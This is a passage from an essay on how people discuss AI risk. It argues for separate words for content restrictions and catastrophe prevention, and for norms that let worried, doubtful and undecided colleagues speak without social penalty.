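A chatbot's refusal to write a rude joke and a test of whether a model can escape human control are both called "safety". One proposal from the effective altruism movement is to use separate words for them. The proposal's supporters worry that people who want to prevent catastrophes end up defending whatever restrictions a company calls safety, including some that mainly serve the company or one political side. With separate words, someone who dislikes chatbots' refusals could support tests for dangerous abilities without seeming to endorse censorship.

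The British government made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias. This doesn't show that the new name made anyone more willing to talk. The boundary between limiting content and preventing catastrophe is also blurred, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does both. People who worry about discrimination by AI may reasonably feel that the new wording leaves out their concern. Naming the harm is often enough, as in "tests for loss of control" or "rules about political content", and doesn't require agreement on what "safety" means.

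### When the opposite opinion becomes costly

Any remedy that makes it easier to voice worry about AI could make it harder to voice doubt. Grace lists politicisation among her remedies, with misgivings, because joining a side is easier than standing alone. But politicisation can leave people on the worried side embarrassed to be calm. She writes that anyone who thinks climate change will probably not be that bad now risks being seen as a terrible person.

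Consensus messages carry the same risk. Geiger and colleagues note that sceptics who learn that they are in the minority may become less willing to speak, but their samples included too few sceptics to test this. If a company announced that 80 percent of its staff were worried about AI, some of those staff might speak more openly, but some of the rest might keep quiet. The company would then be less likely to find out if the doubters were right about the system under discussion.

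It would be unfair to keep the present social penalty just because removing it might create another. But a norm that deserves support has to work the same way whichever side is in the majority. It would let a worried engineer say that a release is dangerous, and a doubtful researcher at an AI safety charity say that the danger is exaggerated, without colleagues thinking less of either. Both would still have to face objections and accept decisions that go against them.

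People can check whether they are being fair by imagining how they would respond to a similar remark from someone with the opposite view. A manager who would ask a doubter for his reasons should do the same with a worried employee, and a charity that forgives an overexcited warning should also forgive an overconfident dismissal.

Undecided people need this protection too, and they are easy to overlook because neither side counts them as its own. If someone says "I don't know how dangerous this is," worried colleagues may tell her she is in denial, and doubtful ones may say she has fallen for the hype. If she starts naming a side just to end the conversation, her colleagues will overestimate how many people have made up their minds. She should be able to say she doesn't know, ask what would settle the question, and give the same answer next month if it is still unsettled.
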